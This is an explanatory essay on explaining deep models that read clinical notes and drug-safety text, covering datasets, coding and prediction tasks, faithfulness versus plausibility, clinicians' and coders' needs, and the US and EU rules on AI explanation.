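# Explaining Deep Models That Read Clinical and Drug-Safety Text

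## What do these models read, and what counts as an explanation?

Hospitals, insurers and drug regulators keep much of what they know about patients as free text. Deep neural networks are programs that learn a task from examples by adjusting millions or billions of internal numbers. They now process some of that text to assign billing codes to hospital stays, estimate a patient's risk of returning to the hospital, pick out suspected side effects of medicines and answer questions about a chart. Researchers who try to explain these networks want to know why a network produced a particular output and how to show the reason to a doctor, medical coder or drug-safety reviewer.

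### The texts

Much of the research concerns the discharge summary, a long narrative that a doctor writes at the end of a hospital stay to explain why the patient came in, what happened, and what should happen next. During the stay, doctors write daily progress notes, nurses write their own notes, and radiologists report on scans. In an emergency department, a triage nurse decides how urgently each patient needs care and types a few lines about the complaint.

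Drug-safety text includes case reports, drug labels and patients' online posts. An individual case safety report describes suspected side effects in one patient, and a clinician, a patient or a company sends it to a regulator. The US Food and Drug Administration collects such reports in a database called FAERS. A drug's label lists the reactions that the manufacturer and regulator already recognise. Online, patients describe side effects in their own words. *Self-Reported Side Effects of Semaglutide and Tirzepatide in Online Communities* (2026), for instance, draws on Reddit posts about two diabetes and weight-loss drugs. Most datasets for finding adverse events come from social media and public research competitions, according to *Adverse Event Extraction from Discharge Summaries* (2025).

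Few hospitals can release notes about real patients. The public collection that health researchers use most is MIMIC, from the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Its third version, MIMIC-III, covers 58,976 admissions of intensive care patients between 2001 and 2012, according to *Review of Natural Language Processing in Pharmacology* (Trajanov, Trajkovski and colleagues, 2023). In *MIMIC-IV-Note* (2023), Johnson, Pollard and colleagues released 331,794 discharge summaries from 145,915 patients across the wider hospital and its emergency department. They replaced names and other identifying details with three underscores, and anyone who wants the files must take a course and sign an agreement. Because all these notes come from one hospital, a model trained on them learns that hospital's habits along with the medicine.

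These texts are hard to process, most obviously because they are long. *A Hybrid Framework with Large Language Models for Rare Disease Phenotyping* (2024) reports that the MIMIC-IV summaries average 1,669 words and range from 87 to 29,684. A whole chart is far longer. In *Clinical Note Bloat Reduction for Efficient LLM Use*, Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues (2026) removed template text and repeated passages from the charts of 1,000 Stanford patients. This cut 47.3% of the text, or about 220,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per patient, which implies that the average chart had more than 400,000 tokens.

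Roughly half of a chart may be repetition. Using a different method, Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia (2022), in *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record*, also found that 50.1% of some 33 billion words in 104 million notes duplicated earlier notes. Copied text can also be out of date. Grattan, Florig and colleagues (2026), in *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste*, studied progress notes from one intensive care unit, where junior doctors had typed or dictated only 16% of the text in their notes. A reviewer checked the copied passages in 173 of those notes against orders, scans and medication records, and found at least one error in 86% of the notes. One note carried forward the words "no new imaging" from two days before, although the patient had had two scans in the past day. Cahoon and colleagues found that language models did about as well on their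 tasks without the repeated text, but this does not show that the text has no effect on a network's output when it is present.

Clinical notes also contain ambiguous abbreviations. "MS" can stand for multiple sclerosis or mental status, as Rajkomar, Loreaux and colleagues (2022) note in *Deciphering clinical abbreviations with a privacy protecting machine learning system*, and *Processing of Short-Form Content in Clinical Narratives* adds morphine sulfate, so the same two letters may name a disease, a finding or a drug. In Rajkomar and colleagues' test, board-certified physicians expanded abbreviations correctly 88.7% of the time, compared with 97.6% for the model. Negation is another difficulty, since notes often list things the patient does not have. A program that only counts words will treat "no evidence of pneumonia" as a mention of pneumonia.

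### The tasks

Assigning ICD codes is the task with the longest record in explanation research. Hospitals use these codes, from the International Classification of Diseases, for billing and statistics. At the Boston hospital, trained staff read the signed notes and choose the codes, as Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues (2023) describe in *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset*. Mullenbach, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2018), in *Explainable Prediction of Medical Codes from Clinical Text*, built a network called CAML to assign codes to MIMIC-III discharge summaries. There are 8,922 possible codes, and human coders assigned an average of 15.9 to each summary. Of the eight codes that CAML ranked highest for each summary, 71% matched the human coders' choices.

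The coders' choices are not always correct, however. Searle, Ibrahim and Dobson (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation and Development of a Silver-Standard*, estimated that MIMIC-III's coders had under-assigned its most frequent codes by up to 35%. A code counted as a network's error may therefore be a diagnosis that the coder missed, and an explanation that points to the relevant sentence would help show this.

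Language models brought new errors to the task. *Automated ICD Classification of Psychiatric Diagnoses* (2026) reports that, without further training, they invent codes, confuse similar diagnoses and cover rare codes poorly. In *Training a Large Language Model for Medical Coding* (2026), further training raised the F1 score of Llama 3-70B, an open model from Meta, from 0.180 to 0.704 on synthetic notes. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and balances missed codes against wrong ones. The score fell to 0.629 when the model also had to locate the supporting text.

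Other networks predict outcomes such as readmission, death, or whether someone in the emergency department will need a bed. *Applications of natural language processing at emergency department triage* (Stewart, Lu and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 20 studies that used triage text, rated 80% of them at high risk of bias, and found only one model in clinical use. In one of the studies, a network that predicted admission from the nurse's free text alone was more accurate than five emergency consultants (0.83 against 0.78), but it identified only 72% of the patients who needed admission, while the consultants identified 90%. Explaining a prediction differs from explaining a code because the note should contain the justification for a code, but it cannot establish that a future event, such as a readmission, will happen.

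In drug safety, a network may detect whether a text reports an adverse drug reaction, extract the drug and the symptom, or match a patient's wording to a standard medical term. Question answering is the newest of the main uses. Stanford, Penn Medicine and Duke all have assistants that let clinicians query a patient's chart. Some question-answering tests require evidence as well as an answer. In the ArchEHR-QA 2026 competition, which *Yale-DM-Lab at ArchEHR-QA 2026* (2026) describes, each of the 167 cases has a patient's question and a note split into numbered sentences. Systems must pick out the smallest set of sentences that supports an answer, and write the answer in at most 75 words.

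### From text to output

All of these networks first turn words into vectors, lists of numbers that are similar for words used in similar ways. Older methods such as word2vec give each word a single vector, so every sense of "MS" has the same vector.

A convolutional network slides a window a few words wide (ten in CAML) along the note and computes a set of numbers at each position. It combines these numbers into a summary of the note, which it uses to give each code a score between 0 and 1. A recurrent network reads the words in order and updates a running memory after each one. Each layer of a transformer rewrites every word's vector as a mixture of information from all positions in the text, so "MS" gets a different vector beside "lesions" than beside "intact". Attention weights set how much each position contributes, and CAML uses a version of them too. BERT, a transformer that many clinical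 studies adapt, learned by filling in words that its developers had masked. A large language model is a much bigger transformer that predicts the next token, adds it to the text and repeats.

None of these designs automatically provides a reason for its output. CAML has about 6 million adjustable numbers and Llama 3-70B about 70 billion, and the output depends on a long chain of arithmetic on these numbers. An engineer can print out every number, but none carries a label such as "patient takes insulin". By contrast, a simple linear model gives each word in the vocabulary one weight and adds up the weights of the words present. As Trajanov and colleagues point out, those weights are the explanation. A language model can write reasons in good English, but it produces that text by the same arithmetic as the answer, so the text needs checking like any other explanation.

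### Three distinctions

An explanation can be local or global. A local explanation covers one case, such as why the model assigned a particular code to a particular note. A global explanation covers the model's behaviour as a whole, such as which phrases make it more likely to assign a diabetes code across all notes.

An explanation can also be post hoc or come by design. A post hoc explanation is produced afterwards, for a model that was not built to explain itself. Two popular post hoc tools, LIME and SHAP, alter the input many times, measure how the output changes and give each word a score. Methods that score words are called saliency methods. A model is interpretable by design when it computes its output from parts that a person can read, as the linear model does. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) argues that "inherently interpretable" is a claim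 that has to pass the same tests as any other explanation method.

Those tests should measure faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects what drove the model's output. Plausibility is how convincing or sensible the explanation looks to a person. An explanation can easily have one without the other, as the following invented case shows.

Suppose a hospital's diabetes clinic opens every note with the template phrase "Care plan reviewed and copy provided". A network trained on these notes learns to rely on the phrase because it nearly always appears with a diabetes code. A new note reads, "Care plan reviewed and copy provided. Continues insulin at night. No new complaints." The network scores diabetes at 0.94, and an explanation tool highlights "insulin". Deleting "insulin" only lowers the score to 0.93, but restoring it and deleting the template phrase lowers the score to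 0.12. The first result alone could mean that either clue was enough for a high score, but the second shows that "insulin" was not enough. The highlight is plausible, because any doctor would accept it, but it is unfaithful, because it doesn't show what the network relied on. A faithful explanation would have highlighted the template phrase, even though that would have looked absurd to a doctor.

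The prediction was correct, but the harm comes later, when another clinic borrows the template or the hospital next door runs the network on notes that lack it. The doctor looking at the explanation might have foreseen this, but the explanation was reassuring.

*Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (2024) examines a classifier that sorts chest X-ray notes from the MIMIC family into those with and without a finding. Normal reports often mention the examination itself, and the classifier had learned to associate the words "chest examination" with normal reports. It predicted "no finding" even for a sentence stating that the chest examination had found signs of disease. The average effect was small. Adding the phrase to every note reduced the share of abnormal notes that the classifier caught by 2.2%.

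Jacovi and Goldberg argue that a panel of doctors cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, since people who already understood the model would not need the explanation. Doctors can judge only whether it is plausible. Better performance by people who use the explanations does not establish faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve, although the highlights would not show how the system reached its answers.

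The same argument applies to explanations that look wrong. *Challenges in Explaining Pretrained Clinical Text Classifiers* (2026) reports that on long discharge summaries LIME often highlights stopwords (words like "the" and "of") or scraps of formatting. This may well be a failure of LIME, but it could also be an accurate account of a model that relies on these items, and the highlights alone can't show which. Ablation might settle it by removing the highlighted items, as in the diabetes case, and checking whether the output changes. Even this has limits, because a set of word scores assumes that words contribute separately, and in "no evidence of pneumonia" they do not. Jacovi and Goldberg think perfect faithfulness is probably out of reach, since any explanation simpler than the model leaves something out. They would rather ask how faithful a method is for particular models and inputs.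 That seems the right question for medicine, where a method might do well on short triage notes and badly on long summaries.

Explaining an output is also different from disclosing what a system is for, how its makers designed it and how they validated it. Mesinovic, Watkinson and Zhu (2023) call this disclosure "transparency" in *Explainable AI for clinical risk prediction*. The hospital in the example could publish the source of its training notes and the network's error rate at three other sites. A careful reader might guess from this that templates would cause trouble, but would not learn why one particular note scored 0.94. A faithful explanation of that note, in turn, would not show how often the network is wrong.

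### What health researchers have used

*From Explainable to Interpretable Deep Learning for Natural Language Processing in Healthcare* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) surveys 42 papers published from 2018 to 2022, selected from 4,147 records in four databases. Attention weights were the most common form of explanation, used in 11 papers. Eight papers relied on the importance of input features, five on knowledge graphs (networks of linked medical facts) and four on t-SNE, which draws vectors as a map. LIME and SHAP were each used in three. Thirty-seven papers offered only local explanations. Most of the 42 papers used private data, and five released their code.

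The review reports a trend towards models that are interpretable by design, with 29 uses against 15 of post hoc methods. This result depends on counting attention as interpretable by design, as Huang and colleagues do, though they acknowledge the dispute over whether attention weights track a model's predictions. If the 11 attention papers were counted as post hoc instead, the balance would reverse to 18 against 26.

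A more worrying problem is that only three of the 42 papers ran a dedicated check on their explanations. One relied on the developers' judgement, another on clinicians', and the third devised a numerical index. If Jacovi and Goldberg are right that human judgement cannot test faithfulness, at most one of the papers ran a test that could.

The review also predates most work on language models, since its search window closed a month after the release of ChatGPT. More of the papers it reviewed used convolutional or recurrent networks than transformers. Among later surveys, *Towards Transparent AI* (2025) sorts explanation methods by type of transformer, and *Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025) discusses asking the model to justify its answer, a method missing from Huang and colleagues' tally.

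## Why do clinicians and medical coders ask for explanations?

Medical coders and clinicians both ask for explanations, but they use them differently. A coder can usually check a suggested code by reading the chart, so a highlighted passage relevant to the code is often enough, even if it did not drive the model's output. Doctors cannot check a risk score from the chart in the same way, so they more often need a faithful explanation, one that shows what drove the output.

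### In the coding office

A coder's first difficulty is finding the relevant passage in the time available. In Scotland a coder gets through about 60 cases a day, or one every seven to eight minutes, according to *Automated clinical coding* (Dong, Falis and colleagues, 2022). *Evaluating real-world deployment of an HL7-CDA-aligned LLM* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that an inpatient record in Taiwan takes 22 minutes on average. The coder may have to combine several documents, some of them contradictory, and the US version of the current classification has about 68,000 diagnosis codes. *The Anatomy of Evidence* (2025) therefore describes the field's goal as building systems that supply text evidence for each code they predict.

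To check a suggested code, a medical coder only needs a pointer to the relevant text in the chart. Suppose a network suggests a diabetes code because of a clinic's template phrase, and a separate search program highlights "type 2 diabetes, on metformin" on page nine. The highlight is unfaithful because it doesn't show why the network suggested the code, but the coder can still read the line, see that it supports the code, and confirm the code if nothing else in the chart contradicts it.

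Coders are stricter than laypeople about what counts as support for a code. *Can Current Explainability Help Provide References in Clinical Notes* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2022, some of them from the coding-automation company AKASA) tested this with 3,813 codes that two of the team's systems had both predicted. For each code, each system extracted a snippet of about 14 words. Two people without coding experience rated 80% of the better system's snippets as informative, while six certified coders accepted only 62%. For the weaker system, the figures were 57% and 9%. In one snippet for "dental caries, unspecified", the only mention of teeth was "multiple dental extractions", which a layperson might well accept even though dentists also pull teeth for reasons other than decay.

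Reading the highlighted snippet also helps coders catch errors. If the snippet for a pneumonia code is "no evidence of pneumonia", the coder can reject the code without knowing how the network went wrong. Highlighting doesn't help when the network misses a code, because there is then nothing to highlight.

Medical coders also have to justify codes to payers. An insurer that questions a bill wants to see the diagnosis in the chart, not the calculations inside the network.

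Coders seem to value seeing the evidence for the codes a system assigns. *MKE-Coder* (2025) describes a system for Chinese records and a study with six coders, two at each of three levels of experience. The coders believed that seeing evidence made them trust and accept the system more. The two with intermediate experience also judged how well each set of evidence supported its code. "Fully supported" meant that a coder could skip the rest of the record, but nearly half of the sets gave only partial support, so the coder had to find the remaining evidence. Most of the time saved comes from skipping the rest of the record, but this is risky because a clinician may withdraw an earlier diagnosis in a later note.

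Trust is a poor measure of an explanation's quality. In a 13-week randomised trial at a hospital in Taiwan, Dai and colleagues gave ten certified coders suggestions from three models and compared the results with manual coding. The assisted coders worked faster without losing accuracy, but their satisfaction varied with experience, certification and generation. If acceptance depends that much on the coder, a coder's approval is weak evidence that the model has shown good evidence for its suggestions.

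### At the bedside

Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues (2019) made an early attempt to ask clinicians what they wanted from explanations. For *What Clinicians Want*, they interviewed ten clinicians at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children, six from intensive care and four from the emergency department. They asked the intensive care group to imagine an alarm for imminent cardiac arrest in a patient who had given no cause for concern. The emergency group imagined a patient who looked well but whose triage information had produced a high-risk score.

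The clinicians mostly saw explanations as a way to justify their own decisions to patients and colleagues. They wanted to know which variables contributed to a score so they could compare it with their own judgement, especially when the two disagreed. A senior emergency doctor said that an unexplained conflict between the model and the clinical protocol would make staff "nervous". The clinicians also asked how certain each prediction was, and suggested showing only the most certain ones because they already had too many alerts to click through. Examples of similar past patients, which researchers often propose as explanations, did not appeal to clinicians under such time pressure.

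The sample was only ten people, most of whom already knew clinical machine learning well. Their wishes are still informative because several of them require an explanation to do more than point to part of the text.

The need for explanations that reflect what the model actually did is clearest when a clinician is deciding whether to override an alarm. For example, a monitor might predict that a toddler on a ward will deteriorate, and its display might attribute the alarm to a fast heart rate. A nurse who knows that the child has been screaming for ten minutes would sensibly discount the alarm. If the model had in fact responded to falling blood oxygen, the nurse would have dismissed a real warning. The display pointed to a real and medically relevant sign, but it was harmful because the nurse took it as an account of what the model had done. The same problem arises when people use explanations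 to catch wrong predictions.

Even a faithful explanation can mislead clinicians. *To explain or not to explain* (2022) warns that they may read the factors in an explanation as causes, when the model has only found correlations. Treating the factor with the highest score may therefore not help the patient.

Justifying a decision to a patient only sometimes requires a faithful explanation of the model. A patient who asks why the doctor recommends a drug wants medical reasons, which the doctor can give from the record and from training. But "the computer flagged you because of your kidney results" is a claim about the model, and it is false unless the explanation is faithful. Sarker, Al-Garadi and colleagues (2021) address this second kind of statement in *Defining Patient-Oriented Natural Language Processing*, a viewpoint article on systems that read clinical text. They argue that clinicians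 who cannot interpret a system's reasons cannot share them when making decisions with patients, and they propose that systems report which span of the note matched a medical concept. *Healthcare AI, explainability, and the human-machine relationship* (2025) similarly argues that physicians should be able to reconstruct which factors were crucial to an output, partly because of their own liability. Both proposals require faithful explanations, so a highlight that merely looked right would not satisfy them.

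Explanations also matter more when doctors have few other ways to check a model's output. *Designing AI tools to advance health equity in resource-constrained low- and middle-income countries* (2026) points out that doctors in richer hospitals can order another test or ask a specialist, while doctors elsewhere often cannot and must rely on the explanation. This makes faithful explanations more valuable to them and unfaithful ones more dangerous.

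More recent interviews suggest clinicians do not always want what these purposes require. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units about a tool that warns of deterioration up to eight hours ahead. The tool used vital signs and other recorded data, and no scenario involved a model reading notes. Twelve of the 14 said that whether the tool agreed with their own thinking affected their trust. Six trusted accurate predictions more than accurate explanations.

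The researchers then showed the clinicians two explanation methods that disagreed about the same correct alarm. In one scenario, the top factor from one method matched the vital sign that had set off the alarm, and none of the other method's factors did. The disagreement didn't bother the clinicians much, since they would have gone to examine the patient anyway.

That is a reasonable way to use an alarm, but agreement with a clinician's own thinking shows only that an explanation is plausible. Someone who judges explanations by plausibility will be most easily misled by errors that look sensible. The exercise could not test this because every alarm in it was correct. Rahman and colleagues also conclude that explanations matter less as users gain experience with a tool. This makes sense if explanations are meant to win initial trust, but it is worrying if they are meant to help catch errors,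 since a familiar model can still be wrong about the next patient.

Clinicians also show little interest in where a model's behavior comes from. *Improving Explainability and Integrability of Medical AI to Promote Health Care Professional Acceptance and Use* (2025) reviews 16 articles on explanation. Fourteen stressed explanations given after the output, and only three addressed data preparation. Yet a network that relies on a clinic's template phrase learned to do so from its training data.

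Explanations most clearly need to be faithful when people use them to discover such a habit, because an explanation that only looks sensible would hide it. Developers and auditors have the most use for this, but clinicians can use it too. One junior emergency doctor in Toronto wanted to understand how a model made its predictions in order to report the conditions that caused false alarms.

Mesinovic, Watkinson and Zhu (2025) stress in *Explainability in the age of large language models for healthcare* that language models do not remove any of these needs. But the models make the two kinds of help easier to confuse, because one fluent paragraph can contain both a citation to a passage and a supposed account of how the model reached its answer.

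### Should hospitals validate models instead?

Some researchers think the attention to explanation is a mistake and that hospitals should instead focus on validation, which means measuring how often a model is right about patients whose data was not used to train it.

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued in 2021 that current explanation methods may help describe a model's behaviour in general but cannot justify a single decision. As Cinà, Röber and colleagues restate the argument in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (2025), a user who sees an explanation for one patient often cannot tell whether it is sensible, and falls back on unsupported intuition. In a 2020 talk reported in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, Ghassemi said that explanations can also lead doctors to trust a model too much. She would use explanations to audit models for flaws and biases,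 and would instead tell doctors when a model is likely to be wrong, for instance because of gaps in its training data.

Cinà and colleagues reply that the objection applies mainly to images. If a method highlights the region of a scan that contains a kidney, nobody knows whether the model responded to the kidney or to something else in the same pixels. They argue that health records are different because an entry such as a glucose level has a clear meaning, so a doctor can judge whether it is a sensible reason for the model's output.

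This reply is only partly convincing for free text. A word means more than a pixel, but a highlight on "pneumonia" does not show whether the network accounted for "no evidence of" in front of it. A highlighted word or glucose level can also be a good reason for a prediction without being what the model based it on.

The 2021 argument is a strong one against using current explanations to override an alarm, catch a wrong prediction, or tell a patient why the model flagged them. It doesn't apply to showing coders the passage behind a suggested code, because they can check the passage against the code without trusting an explanation of how the model works. It also supports using explanations to find out whether a model relies on irrelevant features, since an auditor can look for patterns across thousands of notes.

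The philosopher Alex John London had argued in 2019 that hospitals should instead establish how accurate a system is at a specific task and restrict it to that task. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and how lithium steadies mood is still uncertain. Medicine accepts such treatments because experience and trials show that they help. Plausible theories, on the other hand, have led to harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they thought removing more tissue would keep breast cancer from returning, until trials showed otherwise. Insisting on a simpler but less accurate model would leave some patients without a correct diagnosis.

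Cinà and colleagues answer that hospitals don't have to choose between validation and explanation, since they can validate a model thoroughly and still want explanations. They also doubt the comparison with drugs. Only trained specialists may operate a radiography machine, because its operators need to understand its workings well enough to control the ways it can fail. Because trials are slow and expensive, they also suggest that developers could use explanations to discard implausible models before testing them on patients. This requires faithful explanations, because an unfaithful one could lead developers to discard a good model or keep a bad one.

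In one of London's own examples, a network that predicted death from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as being at lower risk than average. They did survive more often, but only because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. London is right that the network accurately predicted who dies under current care, and would mislead only someone who used it to decide who needs care. But somebody had to notice the asthma pattern to see that danger, because a high accuracy score in validation on past patients would not have revealed it.

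London's argument weakens the demand for explanations as justification. A doctor can honestly tell a patient that a score has proved reliable in people like them, as doctors once did with aspirin. The argument helps less when a doctor must decide whether to override a score, because an error rate of one in ten does not show which scores are wrong. The certainty scores that the Toronto clinicians asked for might help more with that decision. London's argument hardly applies to medical coding, because a hospital cannot defend a bill by saying that its software is usually right.

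In a 2025 review of the debate over explanation in medical AI, Blackman and a co-author found a compelling case against unexplained systems that act on their own, but not against every medical tool that lacks an explanation. How much explanation a hospital should demand may therefore depend on whether a person checks the output.

Little validation has been done, which is also a problem for those who would rely on it. Stewart and colleagues found 20 studies of emergency triage text up to January 2022. None was a randomised trial, and 19 used only past records.

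## What do regulators require?

Most rules require developers to describe a tool's purpose, the data behind it and its test results. Few require anyone to explain why the tool produced a particular output. Several of the more demanding texts are still drafts or will not apply until 2027 or 2028, and the US government has proposed repealing its most detailed disclosure rule.

### The American test for decision-support software

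The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excluded some software from the legal definition of a medical device, so its makers can sell it without permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out the four criteria this software must meet. It must not analyse medical images or signals from instruments. It must work with medical information, such as symptoms, test results or discharge summaries. It must support or offer recommendations to a health professional, since software that advises patients remains a device. It must also enable the professional to "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them.

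This last test, the review test, is the closest American device law comes to a duty to explain, but it is only a condition for an exemption. A tool that fails it counts as a device, and its maker can still market it by meeting FDA's requirements for devices. An accurate network that nobody can explain may therefore reach patients after FDA has examined its safety and effectiveness. The law thus allows good validation to stand in for an explanation, much as London argues.

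FDA issued its current guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued it with a small correction on 29 January. The guidance is final but not binding, and developers may satisfy the Act in other ways. FDA recommends that developers who want to pass the review test tell the professional what the software is for, which patients it suits and what information it needs. They should describe in plain language how they built and validated the algorithm and what data they used. The output should give relevant facts about the patient and point out missing or unexpected data. FDA makes no exception for complex or proprietary software.

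Much of this information is the same for every patient, but some of it concerns the individual recommendation. In one of FDA's examples, a tool that lists treatments for kidney failure passes the review test partly because it shows how the patient's details match the criteria in practice guidelines. Another tool, which was trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites and lists follow-up options after a mammogram, fails the test. Its makers do not adequately disclose which information it takes from the record, or whether they kept the development and validation data separate. They also give the professional no way to understand the "key variables that influenced the recommendations". FDA therefore expects some local explanation from software that seeks the exemption.

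Software that supports time-critical decisions cannot qualify for the exemption, however good its explanation. FDA thinks professionals making such decisions are unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation, and it warns that people under pressure rely too readily on automated suggestions. A sepsis alarm is therefore a device. The 2022 guidance had also treated urgency as a reason to fail the test about recommendations. FDA removed most of that language in January, but the National Law Review noticed one remaining instance, and the correction of 29 January deleted a leftover reference of this kind. Some of FDA's examples still cite both tests.

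### FDA's plans for generative AI

On 18 August 2026, FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, including language models. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance, and it imposes no duties. Formal policy could be months or years away, according to the law firm Covington's summary, *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

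FDA's discussion paper on generative AI medical devices proposes to rate each function by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. Riskier functions would need more evidence. According to the consultancy Innolitics, in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), FDA compares evaluating a device to credentialing a doctor. Developers would first run the device through standardised tests, then confirm its performance in more realistic settings, which might involve anything from old patient records to a prospective study.

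Innolitics lists ten elements for the standardised tests, including recognising emergencies, expressing suitable uncertainty, calculating doses and giving stable answers when someone rewords the question. None tests whether the device's stated reasons match what produced its answer. A language model could apparently do well on all ten while giving a false account of its reasoning, although repeated runs and reworded questions might expose some inconsistencies.

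The paper also suggests a voluntary file in which the developer of an underlying language model could describe its architecture, training data and known failures. FDA would keep the file confidential, and device makers could refer to it with the developer's permission. This would inform the regulator but not the doctor who uses the device.

RAPS's *GenAI* reports that FDA received more than 500 comments. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports rating risk on two scales but wants FDA to refine them, according to its *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that provider groups want technology companies to be responsible for safety and performance because the makers are best equipped to evaluate their tools. This position is reasonable, but it is in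 tension with the Cures Act, which exempts software on the assumption that a professional can check the basis for its advice.

### The American rule on health records

A separate federal rule, HTI-1, binds developers of certified health-record systems, which most US hospitals use. For each predictive tool they supply as part of these systems, developers must disclose 31 "source attributes" (The Regulatory Review, *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI*, 2026). These include the tool's intended use, target patients, known risks, training data and method of external validation (Covington, *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program*, 2026). Users must be able to reach a plain-language description from within the system, on the screen or through a link (HIMSS, *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet*, 2024).

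The California Attorney General (2026) compares these disclosures to a nutrition label. The comparison is apt because both describe a product in general rather than its effect on a particular person. The rule also requires developers to analyse a tool's risks under eight headings, which include intelligibility but not faithfulness.

The Department of Health and Human Services has proposed another rule, HTI-5, that would delete both the source attributes and the risk-management duties. The department cites a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's deregulatory policy, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*. The deletions would take effect on the date of the final rule. HTI-5 was still a proposal when The Regulatory Review described it in August 2026, so the disclosure duties were still in force then.

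The disclosures serve the hospital staff who choose the tools as well as doctors at the bedside, who rarely have time to read them, so low clinical utility is not a fair objection. Someone deciding whether to buy a model for a children's hospital, for example, needs to know if it was trained on adults.

### The European AI Act

The European Union's AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. It distinguishes the provider, usually the company that develops a system, from the deployer, such as a hospital that uses it. A medical system can be high-risk because it is a regulated product, such as a medical device that needs outside assessment, or because its use is listed in Annex III, which includes emergency patient triage and decisions about eligibility for public healthcare.

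Article 13 requires providers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Providers must supply instructions that cover the system's purpose, accuracy, foreseeable risks and, "where applicable", its technical ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output. These disclosures go to the hospital rather than the patient. A provider must therefore describe any explanation feature the system has. It is less clear whether a provider must build one, and this may depend on whether deployers could interpret the output without it.

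Article 14, on human oversight, requires providers to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, watch for over-reliance on it, interpret its output correctly and override it. The article mentions interpretation tools these people may use, but it does not prescribe any.

Article 86 gives people the right to ask a deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of a decision it made that significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanations must cover the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right covers only decisions based on systems in Annex III, and it does not require the deployer to explain how the system computed its output. A hospital might comply by telling a patient that a triage score placed them in a lower category and that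 a nurse confirmed the category after checking their pulse and breathing.

An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 delayed the main high-risk duties days before they were due to apply. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* identifies it as Regulation 2026/1744. Articles 13 and 14 will now apply to systems in Annex III from 2 December 2027 and, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, to systems built into regulated products from 2 August 2028. The delay should leave time to publish technical standards, which may determine how much explanation is enough. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that a provider that follows these standards will be presumed to comply with the Act.

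It is less clear whether the delay affects Article 86. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* describes the delay as covering most of the high-risk duties in Chapter III, but Article 86 is in Chapter IX. The Act's general application date of 2 August 2026 is also unchanged, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*. On that reading, the right in Article 86 already exists. However, Cuatrecasas describe the new date as applying to the Annex III systems themselves, so a hospital could argue that the right covers no systems until December 2027.

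### The right to an explanation under data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, binds any organisation that decides how to use someone's personal data, including a hospital. Under Article 15, a person can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision about them. This right mainly covers decisions that a system makes without meaningful human involvement and that have legal or similarly significant effects.

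The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted these words on 27 February 2025 in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract costing ten euros a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria found her creditworthiness too low. She wanted to know how Dun & Bradstreet had reached that result.

The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her personal data to obtain the result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. If a company regards part of the information as a trade secret, it must give that part to the data protection authority or the court,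 which then weighs the competing interests.

This ruling is in force, and it plainly concerns the explanation of a single output. The condition about human involvement limits its reach in hospitals, since a doctor normally makes the final decision. But in an earlier ruling on the German credit agency SCHUFA, in 2023, the Court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if another organisation "draws strongly" on it. The right might therefore apply in a hospital whose staff accept almost every score.

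### Rules for medicines

Drug regulators mainly oversee companies, and they want those companies to disclose information to them. In January 2025, the FDA issued draft guidance on AI that produces evidence for regulatory decisions about the safety, effectiveness or quality of drugs. Covington still described it as a draft in August 2026. The guidance proposes seven steps, from defining the question the model should answer to judging whether the model is adequate for that use. The evidence a company needs depends on how much the model influences the decision and on the consequences of a mistake.

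One example in the draft is a model that predicts which trial participants might have a life-threatening reaction to a drug. Low-risk participants would go home after their dose, and the others would stay for monitoring. FDA treats the model as high-risk because its output alone would determine who goes home, and a mistake could kill someone. The agency wants the company to describe the model, its data and its testing in detail. FDA acknowledges that complex models can be hard to understand, but it relies on this documentation and does not ask for a reason for each participant's score.

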